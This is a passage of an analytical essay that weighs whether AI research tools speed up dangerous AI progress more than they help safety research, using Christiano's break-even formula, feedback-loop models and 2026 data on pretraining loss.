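The essay mainly argues that small gains in capability compound. Its graph shows capability rising exponentially, with a slight early boost making lethal AI arrive much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the boost in the graph was as large as a third to a half of the remaining progress. He also pointed out that under exponential growth, compounding doesn't change the time saved. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 10% saves log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days, whether it comes one year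 or ten years before lethal AI.

Early gains do matter more if better AI makes AI research faster, so that the growth rate itself rises with capability. The simplest model of this is:

rate of progress = k × capability²

time until progress runs away = 1 / (k × capability)

On this curve, a discovery that raises capability by 10% removes about 9% of the time left. That is about 11 months if ten years remain and about one month if one year remains. No real technology could follow the curve to the end, because computing power or something else would eventually limit progress. But if progress followed this kind of curve, the essay's warning about early gains would be right, even though its graph doesn't support that warning.

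### The case for accelerating

Slower progress isn't automatically safer. Existing models often have abilities that nobody has yet drawn out, which researchers call an overhang. If developers leave an overhang alone, people underestimate AI for longer, and progress is more abrupt when somebody finally uses it. Christiano therefore thinks that faster progress now leads to somewhat slower progress later. Suppose the world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If a later year is twice as valuable, because people take the risks more seriously and can study more dangerous systems, the two effects cancel out:

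−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

In 2023, Christiano still thought that faster progress was probably harmful, though less harmful than it looked. He guessed that faster progress had stopped being helpful around the time of GPT-3. The Conjecture essay answered that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities are safe with which model.

*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a published reply, defends some acceleration more directly. It describes a game with a heavy pendulum between two buttons. Hitting the blue button wins a million dollars, and hitting the red one ends the game. The pendulum is too heavy to push straight to the blue button, so the player has to swing it carefully, sometimes towards the red one. The essay's real example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its makers released for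 anyone to use. According to the essay, Stable Diffusion posed little danger itself but made people take AI and faked images more seriously. The essay proposes judging acceleration by how much it leads society to adapt.

One reader replied that this strategy works best if people know how capable AI has to be before it escapes control, and can all stop before that point. They don't know where that point is, and they may not agree to stop. The essay also gives no way to measure adaptation, so a builder could use its argument to defend almost any release. It does show that a product can teach people what AI can do, a benefit that tests of general capability leave out.

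### One tool, four verdicts

In an example with invented estimates, a ten-person company is planning an assistant to compare arguments and propose experiments. The company expects the assistant to give safety research six extra months of progress and to bring powerful AI forward by half a month. A narrower version that only compares published arguments about AI safety and policy would give one and a half extra months of safety progress and bring powerful AI forward by a tenth of a month. As in Christiano's formula, one month of acceleration cancels out ten months of safety progress.

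| Approach | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Broad: 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1. Narrow: 1.5 − 10 × 0.1 = 0.5 | Build the broad version |
| Hendrycks | The broad version improves planning and research in general | Build the narrow version, if anything |
| Soares | The broad version uses up half a month of serial time | Build it only if serial research can spare the time |
| Oesterheld | Others may soon build the broad version anyway | Build whatever adds most to what others will do |

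Christiano and Hendrycks disagree about how far to trust the estimates. If both accelerations are 40% larger than the company estimated, the broad version has a net value of 6 − 7 = −1, while the narrow version, despite its smaller benefit, still has a positive net value of 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1.

For Soares, the answer depends on which research the assistant speeds up. If it mostly helps large teams read papers, the six months gained don't make up for the half month lost. If it helps a theorist finish two years of thinking in 18 months, it saves more serial time than it loses, and he would have reason to support it. More usefulness doesn't settle the question. Stuhlmüller argued that Elicit's benefits would grow along with its harms. An assistant twice as useful to everyone would double Christiano's total from 1 to 2, but it would also use up a whole month of serial time instead of half a month.

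To apply Oesterheld's approach, suppose general AI companies are about to release agents that propose experiments equally well. Perhaps five of the broad version's six months of benefit and four-fifths of its acceleration would then happen anyway, so its own contribution falls to 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. Suppose also that nobody else is building the narrow version, so it keeps its full benefit, and that four-fifths of its acceleration would happen anyway. It is then worth 1.5 − 10 × 0.02 = 1.3. If the same ten people could instead add three months of safety progress by recording expert judgements of arguments, with equally little acceleration, Oesterheld would have them do that.

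### When AI does some of the AI research

Christiano made these estimates when people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems do a growing share of it, a better research assistant can help to build a better model, and the better model can then run the next version of the assistant. Suppose a fraction r of every gain in research speed comes back as a further gain. Then, as long as r is below 1:

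total speed-up = initial speed-up / (1 − r)

The 0.3% in Christiano's estimate becomes 0.6% if r is 0.5, 1% if r is 0.7 and 3% if r is 0.9. His conclusion that safety researchers speed up progress by less than 1% therefore holds as long as r is below about 0.7, which is a fairly strong feedback loop. If r is 1 or more, each round of gains is at least as large as the one before, and only some other limit, such as computing power, can stop the growth. Each round also takes time, so a tool built shortly before the danger arrives won't have its full effect by then.

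The overhang argument weakens as powerful AI gets closer. Christiano's break-even calculation assumed that later years would be twice as valuable as the present one. If the present year is already as valuable as those later years, losing a year and regaining half a year is a net loss of half a year. He acknowledged in 2023 that faster progress could be significantly harmful if dangerous AI was very near.

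Oesterheld thinks automation makes outsiders' general techniques even more redundant, because a future Claude model could find them too. Publishing such a technique therefore does less harm, but also less good, since safety researchers would soon have had it anyway.

AI labour can also go into safety research, as supporters of better conceptual reasoning hope. The amount that does so depends on how companies use their models. If they assign 1% of their AI workers to safety, better AI workers mostly speed up other work.

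### What the 2026 data show

The best new evidence on the pace of AI research comes from the developers. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

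*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for models released since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so some of the improvement may be specific to programming.

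This is the pattern one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but it could have other causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power that it had been unable to use well, loss would drop quickly without any help from AI. gw doesn't claim this definitely happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until a better one is found. If it is right, progress should slow again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements, whereas a feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research should keep progress fast.

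Loss accelerated, but two capability indices did not. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

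Pretraining loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A research assistant could therefore help developers a great deal without affecting pretraining loss.

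Anthropic's progress also sped up in late 2025, and many people credited the coding agents that its staff use. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) suspects instead that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's roughly doubled in speed about a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they aren't.

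Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. This fits the view that a change in training methods caused much of the acceleration, since faster research in general might have sped up progress on every measure.

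A smaller effect from AI assistance could still be hidden in the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that it fits a jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay had expected a moderate acceleration like this from Anthropic using Mythos in its own work. But the chart has few models, and dprkay also expected a fairly long delay before a new model had such effects, so Anthropic's use of Mythos is harder to credit for an immediate change of slope.

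How much AI assistance matters also depends on how far ideas can substitute for computing power. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks more efficient use of computing power is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If that is right, Christiano's guess that 10% more researchers add only 3% to the speed of progress may be too low. But both people and AI agents need computing power to test their ideas, which limits how much extra labour can add.

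None of these figures measures r, the share of each gain that comes back as faster research. A leading developer could estimate r by randomly assigning research projects to teams using its newest model or teams using the previous one. It would give both groups the same computing power and compare the improvements they found. The developer would then have to estimate how much those improvements sped up the next round of research.

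Limits on AI development would again change how the benefit weighs against faster progress. Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Under such a limit, a tool that speeds up pretraining only makes companies reach the limit sooner and wait there. A tool that speeds up research on monitoring becomes more valuable, because it shortens the wait without skipping the safety work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), thinks developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so companies could keep using it to improve their models while they waited. A research assistant that helped with those improvements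 would still speed up AI.

Feedback matters much more for a tool that AI developers use heavily than for one they use a little. In 2022, Elicit probably added less than 0.04% to the work of machine learning researchers. By Christiano's ratio, in which adding 10% to their work speeds up progress by 3%, that would speed up progress by about 0.012%. Even with strong feedback (r = 0.9), the speed-up would be 0.12%, or about two days over five years. If an assistant added 4% to their work instead, the speed-up before feedback would be 1.2%, and powerful AI expected in five years would arrive about three weeks early, or about six months early if r were 0.9.
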